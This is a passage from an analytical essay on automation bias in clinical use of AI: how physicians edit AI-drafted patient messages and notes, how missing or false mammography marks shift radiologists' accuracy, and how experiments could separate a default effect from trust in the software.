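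The simulation and the deployments differ in other ways that could affect physicians' vigilance. A physician in practice may know the patient, and she is responsible for what happens after she sends a reply. But she may also be answering dozens of messages in an evening, with no researcher watching. The simulation could therefore have overstated or understated how many errors reach patients.

AI-written visit notes come closer to a true default. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, whose software listened to their consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. In the 960 notes with data on editing, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Of the 356 drafts they assessed, they rated 5.3% as containing an error that could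 cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

If serious errors had been equally common in edited and unedited notes, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have contained a serious error and gone unedited. The true number is probably lower, since the physicians had been present at the conversation and could recognize a false account of it. But Taylor and colleagues did not check whether the errors remained in the final notes. Summarizing a conversation is easier than deciding what to tell a patient, so the physicians may have edited lightly because the notes needed fewer changes, not because of a default effect.

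### How much editing a draft needs

Clinicians may leave message drafts unused because the drafts differ from what they want to say. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated this mismatch using a pool of 146,000 patient-clinician conversations at Dartmouth. They had AI models draft replies to a sample of messages, then used another model to compare each draft with a clinician's own reply and work out what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best models, from 2025, would have reduced editing by 25% or 26%.

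A colleague's draft would have done no better than the AI's. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced the estimated editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so a draft can differ greatly from what a particular physician would have written without being wrong.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed that a draft would save physicians much effort only if they had to edit less than 30% of it (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*). Even the best drafts fell well short of that standard, since they would have left about three-quarters of the editing to do.

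But the estimate describes the gap between a draft and what a clinician writes without one, because nobody edited a draft in this analysis and the hospital wasn't using AI drafts for live messages. A physician who has seen the draft may accept much that she wouldn't have written herself, either because it is good enough or because changing it is a nuisance. The difference between the editing that Seegmiller and colleagues predict and the editing that clinicians actually do would be a useful measure of a draft's influence. A hospital could obtain it by randomly assigning some clinicians to reply before seeing the draft and others to reply afterwards.

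The analysis also identified an omission that is hard to catch by editing. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas 2% of replies from models without special instructions or training included such questions. In one example from Dartmouth's account, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft said that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reader checking the draft sentence by sentence might find nothing false in it and not notice the missing question.

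### A cancer the software did not mark

A missing mark on a medical image is an omission of the same kind. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose cases on which the software was often wrong. It failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in 14 others.

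In the 14 cases with a cancer that the AI did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on these cases, readers' gaze came to rest on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), think readers overlooked cancers because they searched less thoroughly when the software failed to mark the right area. That may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in that rate seems small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers that readers had found without AI. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. An average rate for the whole image can't show whether readers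 overlooked a tumour or misjudged it.

Something other than the missing marks may also have caused some of the fall. Every reader did the unaided round first, and no group repeated the test without AI. If the readers had become generally less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer unmarked cancers and raised fewer false alarms, and they did both. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar shift in another test set with an unusually high number of cancers. AI support there lowered readers' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly passed, by 28%.

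Hall reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the software was wrong, which is some evidence against a general shift. This is a little puzzling, since the readers couldn't know which cases those were. The test set had only six normal mammograms that the software had correctly left unmarked, too few to show whether readers also searched less when there was nothing to find.

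Searching less in unmarked areas can help when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The same habit would make them less likely to notice a cancer that the software failed to mark. Whether readers do better overall depends on how often the software misses a cancer, which can't be estimated from Taib's hand-picked cases.

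### Why false alarms did less harm

The readers did much better when the software marked something harmless. On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI (three correctly cleared) to 39% with it (five or six). In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram without AI. Only two did with AI, even though the software had marked three regions.

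An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but to check an unmarked image she has to search all of it, as she would without the software.

But the readers may have been following the software rather than resisting it. It had scored the three regions 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which a reader could easily take to mean that cancer was unlikely. If so, readers relied on the software in both kinds of case, and their reliance happened to help on the false alarms.

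Experience probably makes a difference too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging blood vessels, in brain scans. False AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% with or without the marks. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experienced readers. Taib's readers were also experienced, yet they missed many more cancers with AI. Experience may protect experts better from a false warning than from a missing one, although the two studies used different scans and software.

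Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. However, a lower threshold produces more marks, and mammograms with more marks take longer to read. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, a difference that adds up over the many mammograms in a screening programme.

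### Default or trust in the machine

The mammography result can't be a default effect, because with or without AI, a woman is not recalled if the radiologist does nothing. The likelier causes are reliance on the software and the general change in willingness to recall. To distinguish between them, researchers could show two randomly chosen groups of radiologists the same unmarked mammograms, telling one group that the software had found nothing and the other that it was switched off. Any difference in the number of missed cancers would come from what the radiologists believed about the missing marks.

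How software reports finding nothing may also matter. In four experiments reported in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), university students checking mammograms missed fewer cancers when the software put a definite warning beside suspicious images and nothing beside the others, instead of stating that the others showed no cancer. People seem to rely more on an explicit all-clear than on no message, at least when they have had half an hour's practice.

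Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not accept everything it proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests. The 97% approval rate is consistent with fatigue, trust in the agent and competent review, so it does not by itself show that users are making errors.

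A physician may send an AI draft unchanged because it is already in the box and she is busy, or because she thinks the AI system is usually right. The result is the same, so the effect of the default is hard to separate from the effect of trust. Both reasons could have applied to the physicians in Biro's study, of whom 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 90% said they trusted the AI system's performance.

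Two experiments suggest that trust in AI may matter less than expected. In *Do as AI say*, wrong diagnostic advice made physicians much less accurate, and whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. They made slightly smaller changes to the AI-written abstracts, by about 63 characters on average, but those who trusted AI more edited them about as much as those who trusted it less. Neither experiment varied whether the advice or text would take effect if the expert did nothing.

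A better experiment on patient messages would vary both where the draft appears and who is said to have written it. Researchers would plant the same errors in every draft, then randomly place each draft either in the reply box, ready to send, or beside an empty box. Separately, they would tell physicians that the draft came from either an AI system or a colleague. If replies contained more of the errors when the draft was in the box, whatever its label, the default would be responsible. If they contained more under the AI label, wherever the draft appeared, physicians would be trusting the AI more than a colleague. A further group replying without a draft would show how many of the errors physicians make on their own.
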